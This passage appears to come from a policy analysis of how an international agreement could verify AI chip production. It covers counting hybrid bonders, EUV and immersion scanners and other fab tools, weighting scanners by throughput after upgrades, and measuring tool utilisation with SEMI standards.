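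Besi is a leading supplier of hybrid bonders, but ASMPT, Hanmi and Hanwha also have models. Samsung is installing machines from its own subsidiary, Semes, so an inspector could not check Samsung's declaration against an independent seller's records. CNA's *Besi says ASML is not hybrid bonding rival* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis thinks ASML is developing a hybrid bonder. ASML has not confirmed this, and Besi's chief executive disputes that the two companies will compete.

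The machines also have uses outside AI. ASMPT markets its thermocompression bonders for CPUs as well as HBM, and SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei experimented with the method for mobile chips. Makers of image sensors use wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding, and some makers of 3D NAND use it to join memory cells to their control circuits. Etchers and plating machines for TSVs can also make interposers for products without HBM. A bonder in a known HBM plant is therefore fairly specific evidence of AI production, but a contract packaging company could use the same model for many other purposes.

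ZDNet Korea reports that foundries in China and Taiwan have asked Hanmi for its new packaging bonders. The machines are suitable for packaging AI processors, but the requests do not show what the foundries intend to make.

### If manufacturers change the bonding method

A declaration that listed only thermocompression bonders would work for today's HBM but could fail for the next generations. Suppose SK hynix replaced the 15 machines in the example with 15 hybrid bonders running at 2,000 placements an hour. The declaration would then show no bonders, even though the new machines could stack enough HBM for about 208,000 accelerators a year at a 10% yield, or 1.5 million at 70%.

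Adding "hybrid bonder" to the list would raise the same counting problem as cluster tools. Besi and Applied Materials sell Kinex, a system that combines bonders with cleaning, plasma and measuring equipment. One Kinex can contain one to six bonders, according to Applied Materials' *Hybrid Bonding at Scale* (2025), a brief by the research firm Futurum. On an earnings call, Besi described six integrated lines containing 30 bonders at one logic customer, so that customer could report either six machines or 30.

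The formula would also be wrong for wafer-to-wafer bonding. If a machine joined ten pairs of wafers an hour and each wafer had 500 dies (both numbers are invented), it would join 5,000 dies an hour. Counting it as one thermocompression bonder would understate its speed at least fivefold.

If a plant switches from thermocompression to hybrid bonding, polishing machines rather than bonders could limit its output. Polishing has only a supporting role in thermocompression because microbumps tolerate uneven surfaces, but Counterpoint Research's *Hybrid Bonding Expands from Logic to Memory* calls it critical in hybrid bonding. The plant's old thermocompression bonders could go to a packaging plant. They would stay on the state's list, and anyone using the old conversion factor would still count them as making HBM stacks.

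A definition based on what the machine does would last longer. It could cover any machine that joins dies or wafers with an accuracy of 2 µm or better, with or without solder, and require the state to report each bonding unit and its method. But it would bring image-sensor and flash-memory factories into an agreement about AI. Excluding them would also be risky, because Chinese researchers have proposed using hybrid bonding to combine older logic chips with DRAM and make up for the lack of EUV. Tom's Hardware notes that no foundry has demonstrated mass production of such chips in China.

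## Which tools to declare

A production line cannot make more than its most limited class of tools allows. Suppose a country's scanners could handle 50,000 wafers a month, its etch tools could handle 42,000, and its packaging plants could package the chips from 30,000. The country could turn only 30,000 wafers a month into finished accelerators, so an estimate based on scanners alone would overstate its output by two thirds. Including the etch tools would cut the error to 40%. Including the packaging tools as well would eliminate the error, as long as the conversion factors were exact and nothing else was in short supply.

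With one conversion factor for each class of tool, the rule is:

> output ≤ the smallest value of (number of tools × conversion factor)

A complete count of one class therefore gives a valid upper limit on output if every chip has to pass through that class. Counting more classes can lower the limit but never raise it. Faster tools outside the bottleneck class don't raise output. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites an industry analysis that links AI software to 3–5% higher equipment throughput in some fab applications, and warns that such a gain may not increase the bottleneck tool's throughput. In the example, etch tools that ran 5% faster could handle 44,100 wafers a month, but output would stay at 30,000.

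The rule can fail when a manufacturer has a stockpile, because later steps can then run faster than earlier ones. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025. Most of them used a stock of TSMC wafers that had entered China before US sanctions took effect, according to the American Enterprise Institute report. Nobody could have predicted those chips by counting China's scanners. A declaration would therefore need to cover stocks of unpackaged chips and HBM as well as tools.

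### Why lithography is often the bottleneck

A fab cannot match the capacity of every tool class exactly, so its planners have to choose which machines will sometimes stand idle, and they have good reason to keep the most expensive ones busy. Lithography tools are often the most expensive in the fab, according to the book chapter *Lithography Costs*. Even where they are not, a fab needs many of them, because lithography patterns many layers while most other tools serve only a few steps. The cheapest plan is usually to buy just enough scanners for the target output and slightly more than enough of every other tool.

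Scanners also take a long time to arrive. In a master's thesis, Page (2001) gave a lead time of one to two years for steppers, the forerunners of scanners. A fab that runs short of simpler tools can often get more of them sooner.

The cost argument is stronger for logic than for memory. Patel estimates that EUV lithography makes up about 28% of the cost of a finished 3 nm wafer, compared with a percentage in the teens for DRAM. The argument also matters less when AI chips are scarce. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion, while the EUV scanners needed to make its chips cost about $1.2 billion. A chipmaker that can sell every wafer would be willing to pay for more scanners. If scanners limit an AI chip fab today, the cause is more likely to be ASML's limited output than the scanners' price.

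Even a planned bottleneck has some slack. FabTime, a newsletter on fab management, reports that planners usually allow a buffer of about 15% on all tools so that wafers don't wait too long between steps. A fab that gave up this buffer could increase its wafer starts by up to 18%, though each wafer would take longer to finish.

The plan can also fail once production begins. Page called steppers the most "mix sensitive" tools in a fab, meaning that the number needed depends heavily on which products the fab makes. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) describes bottlenecks that shift with the product mix, the machines available, the priority of each lot and random variation in processing times. According to the paper, the common practice of ranking tools by utilisation can overlook a machine with long queues. A fab's own engineers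 have trouble finding the bottleneck even with full production data, so inspectors with only a list of machines would have more trouble.

Scanners of the same model are not fully interchangeable. SemiAnalysis reports that a fab may run a particular photomask on only one EUV scanner, the one with the best yield or the most manageable defects. Wafers could then queue for one scanner while another sits idle. This should matter most in fabs that make dozens or hundreds of designs a year, and least in a fab that makes a single accelerator design for months.

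### How the limit on AI chips has moved

The main limit on AI computing has changed several times in a few years. In a 2026 conversation, Patel and his interviewer date the shortage of CoWoS packaging to a couple of years earlier, and the shortage of power and data centres to 2025. Patel says these problems were quicker to solve because packaging is much simpler than chipmaking and a data centre takes less than a year to build. A power shortage limits how many chips their owners can run but, unlike a tool shortage, does not stop fabs from making them.

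In 2026 the limit moved back to the production of logic and memory chips. Patel says the biggest shortage within chipmaking this year and next is of cleanrooms. A fab takes two to three years to build, and memory makers had built no new ones for three or four years because prices were low. He expects little new space for memory tools until late 2027 or 2028. While cleanrooms are scarce, no class of tool is the bottleneck, because even chipmakers that could buy more machines have nowhere to put them.

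Patel expects EUV scanners to become the limit by 2028 or 2029. He forecast that ASML would make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. He doubts that ASML could go much faster, because the optics and other main components come from specialised suppliers who cannot quickly train new staff.

ASML's own plans are somewhat more ambitious. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 low-NA EUV scanners. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would raise annual capacity to about 85 and then 110, passing 100 about two years earlier than Patel expected. The company gave the same percentages for immersion scanners, so it could go from about 130 in 2026 to 170 in 2027 and 220 in 2028. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese transcript and summary of ASML's earnings call,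 adds that none of this expansion requires new cleanrooms at ASML.

The faster schedule would raise Patel's forecast of 700 scanners by only 4% to 11%. If ASML carried out both increases and then held production at 110 a year, it would make about 480 low-NA scanners from 2026 to 2030. Adding these to the 250 to 300 that Patel counts today gives 730 to 780.

In October, ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said the company's planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML was looking for ways to exceed its 2028 plan, and some customers were already asking about machines for 2030. Scanners could therefore become the limit on chip output as early as 2027, provided the new cleanrooms are ready for them. But orders can overstate need, because a chipmaker that fears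 a shortage has a reason to order early and ask for too much.

The limit may be different in China. The American Enterprise Institute report lists three bottlenecks for Chinese AI chips: logic fabrication, memory fabrication and packaging. It describes logic as the most important and the hardest to overcome. But immersion scanners are probably not in short supply, since China seems to have far more of them than its current output of advanced wafers requires.

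Memory production could also become less dependent on scanners. Patel thinks manufacturers will probably adopt 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically within a single chip, by the end of this decade or early in the next. Each EUV pass would then produce far more memory, and fabs would need a very different set of deposition and etch tools. For now, DRAM is becoming more dependent on scanners. ASML's management said in July that newer DRAM processes were adding both EUV and immersion layers, according to StatementDog.

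### Comparing the tool classes

A good class of tool to declare would limit chip output, have few uses outside AI, come from few suppliers, be easy to count, and be hard to replace. None of the four classes meets all five conditions.

| Tool class | Power to limit output | Specificity to AI chips | Suppliers | Ease of counting | Ease of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | High in advanced logic, especially from 2028 | Low | ASML only | High | Low, but immersion scanners can do the work in more passes |
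| Immersion scanners | High in principle without EUV, but China seems to have a surplus | Very low | ASML has about 90% of shipments | Fairly high | Moderate, by EUV or future Chinese machines |
| Deposition and etch chambers | Varies by fab | Very low | Several, including Chinese firms | Low | High between similar chambers, low between different types |
| TSV and bonding tools | High for HBM, but easy to expand | Fairly high in an HBM plant | Several | Moderate, and easy to hide | Moderate, between bonding methods |

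EUV scanners are poor evidence of AI production because many other chips need them. ASML sells to both memory and logic makers, which accounted for 46% and 54% of its total equipment revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A scanner could also move from a logic fab to a memory fab more easily than the fab itself could change products. Patel says nobody can quickly convert a logic fab to DRAM, or the reverse, because the two need different deposition and etch tools.

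The definition of an EUV scanner would have to include high-NA models. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel has qualified some layers of its 18A process on both low-NA and high-NA scanners, with matching yields. If only low-NA scanners had to be declared, Intel could move those layers to high-NA machines and appear to have less capacity than it does.

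ASML's large share of immersion scanners may not last. Patel is confident that by 2030 China will make fully domestic DUV scanners, which Dutch sales records would not include. He guesses that China could produce about 100 a year, though he calls this "a shot in the dark".

Packaging is more concentrated than its tools are. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC dominates the CoWoS packaging used in frontier accelerators, and that no alternative has comparable scale or yield. Inspectors might therefore find it easier to visit the few large packaging plants than to trace every bonder. This advantage would shrink if other companies built packaging plants, which they could do faster than building a fab.

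### One class, a basket or a list for each route

The simplest agreement would cover only EUV scanners, which are few and come from a single supplier. The resulting upper limit on output would hold for all chips made with EUV, whichever tool was the bottleneck.

An agreement could instead cover EUV scanners, immersion scanners and the bonders that stack HBM. Inspectors would estimate how many accelerators the EUV and immersion routes could each supply with logic chips, and add the two figures, since each route can work without the other. They would then compare the total with the number of accelerators that the HBM could supply, and use the lower figure.

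The most detailed option is a separate list for each production route. EUV fabs would declare their scanners, immersion-only fabs would add deposition and etch chambers, and HBM plants would add the tools that make TSVs. This could give tighter limits, but states would have to agree on which route each fab follows.

For an EUV logic fab, the longer lists add little. A fab with ten EUV scanners, each running at the highest rate considered earlier (1.81 million passes a year), would have enough EUV capacity for about 907,000 wafers a year at 20 passes per wafer. A 3 nm wafer has about 50 other layers. If each needed one immersion pass, the fab would need about 30 immersion scanners to keep up, even at the record rate of 1.5 million passes a year each. But fabs print some of those layers on older machines, so if the fab had only 15 immersion scanners, inspectors could not safely halve the limit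 without knowing how many layers were printed that way.

Declaring only EUV scanners is not enough, because a fab that uses only immersion scanners would have nothing to declare. The basket would at least produce a number for such a fab, but the output estimates based on China's immersion scanners are about ten times actual production or more. Adding etch chambers could help. In the earlier example of 90 scanners with only 200 chambers, it would cut the limit on output to about a quarter, though Chinese toolmakers could soon supply the missing chambers.

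The basket is most useful at an HBM plant. Suppose a plant has ten EUV scanners and 15 thermocompression bonders. At Patel's rate and five passes per DRAM wafer, the scanners could support about 1.2 million wafers a year. Under the earlier bonding example's assumptions about dies, stacks and yield, that is enough memory for 4.3 million accelerators. The bonders could stack enough for only 730,000. Including the bonders in the declaration therefore lowers the limit on accelerator output almost sixfold, because most of the plant's DRAM must go into products other than HBM.

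However, inspectors cannot always apply the lower figure to a single country. TSMC makes most advanced logic in Taiwan, while SK hynix makes HBM in South Korea. A country with logic fabs and no bonders would appear unable to make any accelerators, even though it could import HBM or send its chips abroad for packaging. The calculation works for all the parties together if they don't trade with outsiders, or for a country that cannot obtain the missing parts elsewhere.

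With separate lists, a fab's owner might also describe its route falsely. A company could register a fab for 28 nm chips, declare no deposition or etch chambers, and then use multipatterning to make 7 nm chips. The American Enterprise Institute report describes a similar weakness in export controls, which often depend on what the buyer says it will make. It reports that SMIC has been testing an immersion scanner designed for 28 nm on 7 nm chips and possibly on 5 nm ones. It recommends rules based on measurable properties, such as wavelength, lens aperture and overlay accuracy. The same properties could determine which fabs must provide the longer list, whatever their owners say they make.

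The small basket looks like the best starting point, with deposition and etch chambers added for fabs whose immersion scanners are accurate enough for advanced chips. This combination would cover both current ways of making logic chips, as well as the stacking of HBM, without requiring thousands of chamber records from every fab. It would still give only a loose limit for China, where the surplus of immersion scanners is largest.

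### Building spare capacity in undeclared classes

A state could follow such an agreement exactly and still prepare to make more chips. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the agreement covered only scanners. The state could add etch and packaging tools until both could handle 50,000 wafers a month. Its output would rise from 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month without any change to its declaration. Inspectors would still have a correct upper limit on output, but they would miss the two-thirds increase.

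Declaring only the current bottleneck would create a different risk. If the agreement covered packaging tools alone, the calculated limit would be 30,000, which is correct at first. But the state could expand its undeclared fabs under the pretext of making phone chips, and buy the packaging tools last. Inspectors would see a change only when the state was almost ready to make more AI chips.

The last step could be cheap for the HBM plant. To stack all the DRAM that its ten scanners could support, it would need about 74 more bonders, which would cost about $140 million at $1.9 million each. That is less than half the price of one EUV scanner, which Patel estimates at $300–400 million. The plant would also need more tools for making TSVs, but not more scanners. Tools that take years to obtain therefore give inspectors the earliest warning, while tools that a plant can add quickly give a closer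 estimate of what it can make now, which is a further reason to declare some of each.

How soon the new capacity produced chips would depend on which tools had been missing. *Between Spark and Silicon* cites a 2021 industry estimate that a wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in production on an advanced process. If the state had lacked etch tools, it would have to wait about that long for the extra wafers. If it had lacked only packaging tools, it could have stored the surplus chips. In the example, the fabs could process 12,000 more wafers a month than the packaging plants could use. After a year, the state would have the chips from 144,000 wafers, almost five months of its normal output, ready to package once it had the new tools.

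A state could also prepare by acquiring cleanrooms, which a list of tools would not include. Patel says that Micron needed space, so it bought a fab in Taiwan that made older chips. A state could do this too, or build cleanrooms and leave them empty, so that it could install new tools as soon as they arrived. A declaration could account for this by giving the cleanroom floor area at each site, which inspectors could compare with satellite images of the buildings.

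## Upgrades and new models

A chipmaker can increase output without more floor space by speeding up the scanners it already has. Suppose a state declares 100 NXE:3800E scanners, each rated at 195 wafers per hour, and the owner then upgrades all of them to 230. Their combined rating rises 18%, from 19,500 wafers per hour to 23,000, but the declaration still lists 100 scanners. Achieving the same gain without upgrades would take about 15 new scanners, nearly a quarter of the low-NA machines that ASML expected to ship in 2026.

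At 90% availability, the upgrade adds about 28 million passes a year, enough for nearly 14 gigawatts of AI chips at Patel's 2 million passes per gigawatt. If the scanners started from the slower speed Patel assumes, the same 18% gain could add about five gigawatts. The fab's other tools would have to keep up, but the 15% buffer that FabTime describes would be almost exactly enough.

A fleet of 100 scanners is realistic. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report, records sales of 86 NXE scanners in 2024 and 2025, though some were probably the older NXE:3600D.

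### Rated throughput by model

ASML's documents support the main EUV figures in the table below, but they give two different throughputs for the NXE:3800E. ASML's *Strategic report* gives its full specification as 220 wafers per hour, 37% more than the NXE:3600D, while a few pages earlier in the same annual report, the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, gives 230. The launch figure of 195 comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond*, and the figures for future models come from its later article on ASML's roadmap.

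| Model | First shipped or planned | Rated wafers per hour | Test dose (mJ/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | About 2021 | 160 | 30 |
| NXE:3800E at launch | March 2024 | 195 | 30 |
| NXE:3800E, full specification | 2025 | 220 | 30 |
| NXE:3800E, highest figure | 2025 | 230 | Not given |
| NXE:3800F | Early 2027 | 260 | Not given |
| NXE:4200G | 2030–31 | 300 | Not given |
| NXE:4200H | 2032–33 | 330 | Not given |
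| EXE:5000 (high-NA) | December 2023 | 110, or 75 with stitching | Not given |
| EXE:5200B (high-NA) | April 2025 | 175, or 135 with stitching | 50 |
| NXT:1980Di (immersion) | 2015 | 275 | Not given |
| NXT:2100i (immersion) | Current | 295 | Not given |
| Next immersion model | Planned | 330 | Not given |

For 100 scanners, the difference between ratings of 220 and 230 equals the output of more than four machines. An agreement that used these ratings would have to specify which one applied.

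The high-NA scanners have two ratings because they print only half the usual field (429 square millimetres). A die as large as the H100's does not fit, so the scanner must print it in two halves and join them, which is called stitching. The lower rating is therefore more relevant for the largest AI chips. It may also be better tested, since van Gerven's article in Bits&Chips reports that the EXE:5200B reached 135 wafers per hour in acceptance tests.

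New models can also raise output without changing the number of scanners. A fab that replaced 100 NXE:3600Ds with 100 NXE:3800Fs would increase its output by 63%. The old machines would probably keep working elsewhere, since about 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use. Immersion scanners have improved much more slowly, with output rising only 7% from the NXT:1980Di to the NXT:2100i. The American Enterprise Institute report lists 330 wafers per hour as the top speed of current immersion scanners, but Tom's Hardware describes a machine that fast as a future product.

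### Where the extra output comes from

A brighter light source delivers the same dose in less time. ASML credits an improved source for the EXE:5200B's 60% gain over the EXE:5000. In April 2025 the company also demonstrated a 1,000-watt source. Malik writes in *The Future Of EUV* that the EXE:5200B already uses it, but ASML describes it in its annual report as a step towards faster machines. A fab can also use the extra light to raise the dose instead of the speed. Fewer chips then fail, so chip output rises even though the scanner and wafer counts stay the same.

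Faster mechanical parts and better software shorten the rest of the cycle. The NXE:3800E has a new wafer handler and faster stages, the platforms that carry the wafer during exposure (ASML, *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*). Fitting hardware like this to an older scanner would take spare parts and downtime, which inspectors might notice. Software upgrades leave much less evidence. ASML's Roger Dassen said in a July interview (ASML, 2026) that much of the upgrade business is "software led" and takes little machine time, so customers get the improvement at once.

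Availability can improve without any change to a scanner's rating. Van Gerven's figure for high-NA scanners was 84% in July 2026, and by October it was approaching 90%, according to Tom's Hardware. If both figures measure the same thing, each scanner's available time rose by up to 7% in three months. Average EUV availability had earlier risen by nearly a fifth between 2019 and 2022. An upper limit on output that assumes 90% availability from the start already allows for most of these gains, but an estimate of actual output has to be updated as availability improves.

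The number of passes can also fall. Malik, drawing on papers by ASML staff, reports that Intel found high-NA can cut three exposures to one. In the earlier example, a fab's ten EUV scanners can process about 907,000 wafers a year at 20 passes per wafer. If six of those passes print two difficult layers, three for each, moving both layers to high-NA scanners leaves 14 low-NA passes per wafer, and the same ten machines can process 1.3 million wafers a year, or 43% more. The fab would need two EXE:5200Bs, or three if its chips needed stitching, so its scanner count would rise by only 20% or 30%.

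High-NA has probably had little effect on AI chips so far. Intel uses it for selected layers of some PC processors, and the million wafers it has processed include tests and research, according to ASML. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung plans to introduce high-NA for DRAM in 2028, while TSMC plans to wait until 2030 or 2031.

A fab can also cut passes without high-NA, as TSMC did between N3B and N3E. But newer processes generally need more EUV layers, so a revision could raise or lower the conversion factor.

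### How large field upgrades have become

ASML reports revenue from field upgrades and servicing as a single figure. It rose 26%, from €6.5 billion in 2024 to €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of the company's sales. The number of EUV scanners sold rose only from 44 to 48. ASML attributes the revenue growth to a larger installed base, heavier use by some customers and more upgrades to NXE scanners.

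The annual report says that NXE:3800E upgrades moved a "substantial portion" of EUV system revenue into this category. Apparently, ASML sold some scanners before they met the full specification and recorded part of the revenue when it upgraded them. If so, part of the growth came from bringing scanners up to a speed that ASML had already promised.

Growth has been faster since then. ASML (2025) reported €2.0 billion of service and upgrade revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports €3.29 billion for the same quarter of 2026. ASML (2026) reported €2.5 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and €2.8 billion for the second, which brings the nine-month total to about €8.6 billion, more than in all of 2025. Revenue was €300 million above expectations in the second quarter and about €400 million above in the third, mainly because customers bought more upgrades.

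These sums don't show how many wafers the upgrades added, because they include servicing and an upgrade's price may not be proportional to the capacity it adds.

Upgrades are attractive because they avoid the shortages of scanners and cleanrooms. In the earnings call transcript *ASML Holding NV*, ASML's management describes them as a fast way to add capacity "within your existing footprint". In October 2026, Fouquet said upgrades continued to give customers "significant wafer capacity", according to dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). A scanner count would therefore become outdated fastest when new scanners were hardest to get, which is also when EUV scanners are most likely to limit chip output.

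### Declaring configurations and weighting the count

Declaring each scanner's model would distinguish an NXE:3600D from an NXE:3800E, but it would not show whether an NXE:3800E can run at 195, 220 or 230 wafers per hour. A scanner's model can also change, because ASML sells packages that turn older systems into improved models. States would therefore also have to declare each scanner's configuration, including the power of the light source, the versions of the stages and wafer handler, the software release and any optional features in use. Baker's imagined agreement covers technical specifications, so it would provide some of this information.

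A truthful list of configurations would reveal the upgrade of the 100 scanners, but would not by itself show how much more they could produce. For that, the parties could weight each scanner by its speed:

> weighted count = sum of (number of scanners × rated throughput) ÷ reference throughput

Nuclear experts similarly state centrifuge capacity in units of enrichment work instead of counting machines. The next table applies the formula to an invented fleet of 95 low-NA scanners, using the NXE:3600D's 160 wafers per hour as the reference.

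| Scanners | Rated wafers per hour | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 NXE:3600D | 160 | 1.00 | 40.0 |
| 30 NXE:3800E, not upgraded | 195 | 1.22 | 36.6 |
| 25 NXE:3800E, upgraded | 230 | 1.44 | 35.9 |
| Whole fleet | | | 112.5 |

At 90% availability, one reference scanner makes 1.26 million passes a year, so this fleet could make 142 million, enough for 7.1 million wafers at 20 passes each. Without weights, inspectors would have to treat all 95 scanners as the fastest type to get a safe upper limit, which would be 8.6 million wafers. Weighting lowers that limit by 18%. The weighted count also reflects upgrades, and would rise to 119.1 if the owner brought the other 30 NXE:3800Es up to 230 passes an hour.

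High-NA scanners are harder to weight. An EXE:5200B counts as 1.09 reference scanners by rated speed alone. If each of its exposures replaces two low-NA ones, as Harchandani counts them, the weight is 2.19, and if each replaces three, it is 3.28. Stitching would reduce any of these weights by 23%. The speed ratings also assume different doses, 50 millijoules for the EXE:5200B and 30 for the NXE:3600D. A state with many high-NA scanners would argue for a low weight, and could cite layers that need only one low-NA exposure.

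Immersion scanners would need a separate total. Otherwise, an NXT:2100i, which processes 295 wafers per hour, would count as 1.84 reference scanners, even though it needs more passes for the finest layers.

### Notices and revisions

Weights are useful only if the parties know about each upgrade. An agreement could require owners to give notice before installing one, because software upgrades take effect quickly. If the owner of the 100 scanners upgraded them at the start of a quarter and reported it at the end, the scanners could make an extra 6.9 million passes, enough for more than three gigawatts of AI chips at the rated speed.

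The parties would have to decide how large an upgrade must be before it requires notice. Existing export controls offer one possible threshold. According to Tom's Hardware, servicing restrictions bar ASML from raising the throughput of scanners installed in China by more than 1% or improving their overlay. A notice rule could use the same 1% threshold, but if it applied to each upgrade separately, an owner could go from 195 to 230 wafers per hour in 17 steps of 1% without giving notice. The threshold should therefore apply to the total change since the last declaration. Overlay improvements should also require notice, because a scanner that aligns more accurately can print finer layers without running any faster.

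The weights also need revising. The NXE:3800E's rating rose from 195 to 230 within about two years, so a five-year schedule could have missed the change. Annual revisions would keep up better, but negotiating weights that often could be difficult. Under a cap on weighted capacity, raising a weight could put a state over its limit even if it had done nothing. It would be simpler to agree on a test and set the weights from its results, with a provisional weight for each new model.

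Another option is to give every scanner the weight of the fastest version its owner could upgrade it to. The parties could then ignore upgrades up to that speed, but they would overstate the capacity of slower machines. The top speed is also hard to know in advance. In March 2024, ASML promised that an upgrade would bring the NXE:3800E to 220 wafers per hour. A weight based on that speed would now be about 4% too low.

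### Where weighted counts fail

A rating measures speed at one dose, and an upgrade may help more or less at the dose a fab uses. Upgrading an NXE:3800E from 195 to 230 wafers per hour saves 2.8 seconds per wafer at 30 millijoules. ASML's two ratings for the older NXE:3400C imply that about 10 seconds of the time per wafer do not depend on the dose. Assuming the same is true of the NXE:3800E before the upgrade, its throughput at 60 millijoules would rise by 12% if the saving came entirely from faster handling, and by 26% if it came entirely from a brighter source. The scanner's weight would rise by 18% in both cases, because it follows the rating.

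Fabs can also raise a scanner's throughput without modifying it. A more sensitive resist needs less light, and ASML rates the NXE:3400C as 26% faster at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimeter than at 30. A rule about scanner upgrades would not cover a change of resist.

An owner might also have its own engineers, or a company other than ASML, modify a scanner. Chinese fabs have the most reason to try this because of the 1% restriction on ASML. ASML's records would still show an unmodified machine, and the state could keep declaring the old rating. A duty to give notice would cover such changes, but inspectors would need evidence beyond those records to discover a violation.

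Daily exposure counts could provide some evidence of upgrades. A scanner rated at 195 wafers per hour can expose at most 4,680 wafers in a day, so a log showing 5,000 would mean that the owner had upgraded it or was using a lower dose than in ASML's test. But a scanner secretly upgraded to 230 wafers per hour could stay below 4,680 by standing idle for four hours a day.

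## Installed capacity and actual use

Even if a state hides no upgrades, a list of its machines doesn't show how much each one is used. Most scanners are idle for part of the day while they wait for wafers, maintenance or repairs, and some may still be in their crates. Inspectors would have to know what each machine is doing to estimate how much the state is producing, or how much more it could produce at short notice.

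### The states a tool can be in

The chip industry already has standard terms for this. SEMI's E10 specification, first published in 1986, assigns every hour of a tool's time to one of six states, which FabTime (2009) describes as follows:

- Productive: the tool is processing wafers, including any it has to redo.
- Standby: the tool could run but nobody is using it, perhaps for lack of wafers or an operator.
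- Engineering: engineers are using the tool for experiments, such as testing a new process.
- Scheduled downtime: the fab has stopped the tool for planned maintenance or set-up.
- Unscheduled downtime: the tool has failed and is awaiting repair, under repair or going through checks afterwards.
- Nonscheduled: the fab has no plans to use the tool, for example during a factory shutdown.

E10 is meant to help chipmakers and toolmakers agree on how well a tool performs. It has no separate state for a scanner in its crate, or for one that is installed but not yet qualified for production. An AI agreement would need both states, because a crated scanner and one on standby are both idle, but the one on standby could start within the hour.

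Engineering time can cause disagreement too. A scanner running experiments is in working order, so maintenance staff may count it as available, but production staff can't use it. INFICON's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* advises fabs to record downtime whenever production could not have used the tool, even if engineers were working on it.

### One month of a scanner's time

The table follows an invented scanner through a 30-day month in a fab that runs day and night.

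| State | Hours in this state | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Whole month | | 720 |
| Nonscheduled | 0 | 720 |
| Scheduled downtime | 48 | 672 |
| Unscheduled downtime | 36 | 636 |
| Engineering | 36 | 600 |
| Standby | 120 | 480 |
| Productive | 480 | 0 |

The scanner's availability is 88% if engineering hours count as available and 83% if they don't. Its utilisation is 80%, because it processed wafers for 480 of the 600 hours it was available for production.

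Another SEMI standard, E79, defines overall equipment efficiency, which also takes account of speed and quality. OPC Foundation's *C.2.4 Calculation of the OEE* gives a general formula for industrial machines:

> overall equipment effectiveness = availability × effectiveness × quality rate

E79 counts engineering time against efficiency rather than availability, so the scanner's availability is 88%. It spent 75% of its available hours on production. If its rated throughput is 200 wafers per hour and it averaged 150, it ran at 75% of its rated speed. Together, these two figures give an efficiency of 57%. If 2% of its passes were faulty and had to be repeated, its quality rate is 98%. Multiplying availability, efficiency and quality gives an overall effectiveness of 49%.

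At its rated speed, the scanner could have made 144,000 passes in 720 hours. It made 72,000, of which 70,560 were good. An inspector who assumed the rated speed and 90% availability would have set the upper limit at 129,600 passes, 1.8 times the actual number.

A scanner that works perfectly can still score low if the fab has no wafers for it to process. *OEE and equipment effectiveness* (2007) criticises the standard measure and proposes one for the machine alone. If the standby and engineering hours in the example did not count against the scanner, its score would rise from 49% to 65%. The higher figure is closer to what the scanner could do with a steady supply of wafers, so it would be more useful for estimating how fast a state could expand production.

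### What chipmakers report

SMIC (2026) reported a utilisation rate of 93.7% for the second quarter of 2026. This rate is the wafers SMIC produced divided by its estimated capacity for the quarter, so it is a different measure from the 80% in the example. The rate rose to 97.3% in the third quarter, according to the Chinese news report *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (凤凰网, 2026).

SMIC's utilization rate was far lower in the last downturn. *Worldwide foundry revenue decelerates in Q1 2023 except for China's Hua Hong* (Yuan, 2023) gives an analyst's figures of 68.1% for SMIC, the low 70s for TSMC, 72% for the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC and under 60% for its smaller rival PSMC. A company whose rate rose from 68.1% to 97.3% would produce 43% more wafers with the same tools.

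SMIC's shipments rose 5.7% in the third quarter of 2026. About two-thirds of that increase came from a higher utilisation rate and the rest from added capacity. Inspectors counting tools could have noticed only the added capacity.

The capacity figure is an estimate, and a fab can exceed it. Hua Hong reported using 102.8% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *China’s Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026). The same article reports that SMIC planned to use around 95% of its capacity and keep about 5% for research, but passed 97% in the next quarter.

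A change in the rate can also have several causes. SMIC's rate fell by five percentage points to 92.1% in the third quarter of 2022. According to TechInsights' *SMIC Reports 2022 Third Quarter Results* (2022), management attributed the fall to weaker demand, annual maintenance at some fabs, and new capacity of 32,000 wafers a month. Machines idle for lack of orders could have restarted at once, but those under maintenance could not, and the rate does not show how many were in each group.

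### What a company's rate leaves out

SMIC reports a single utilisation rate for all its fabs and counts wafers in 8-inch equivalents. A 300-millimetre wafer counts as 2.25 of these by area. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 advanced wafers a month is therefore about 112,500 8-inch equivalents, or 10% of SMIC's total capacity in the second quarter of 2026. If SMIC stopped all its advanced production and changed nothing else, its company-wide rate would fall by only about ten percentage points.

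The rate also counts finished wafers, not scanner passes. If etch tools limit a fab's output and it has twice as many scanners as that output requires, it could report 97% utilisation while its scanners stood idle half the time. Scanners still in crates wouldn't affect the rate, since they are not part of the fab's capacity.

The utilization rate also does not show which chips a fab is making. SMIC divides its wafer revenue among smartphones, computers and tablets, consumer electronics, connected devices, and industrial and automotive uses, with no category for AI processors. SMIC says AI has raised demand, but TrendForce describes that demand as orders for supporting chips, such as those that manage a server's power supply. Higher utilization at SMIC is therefore poor evidence that it is making more Ascend processors.

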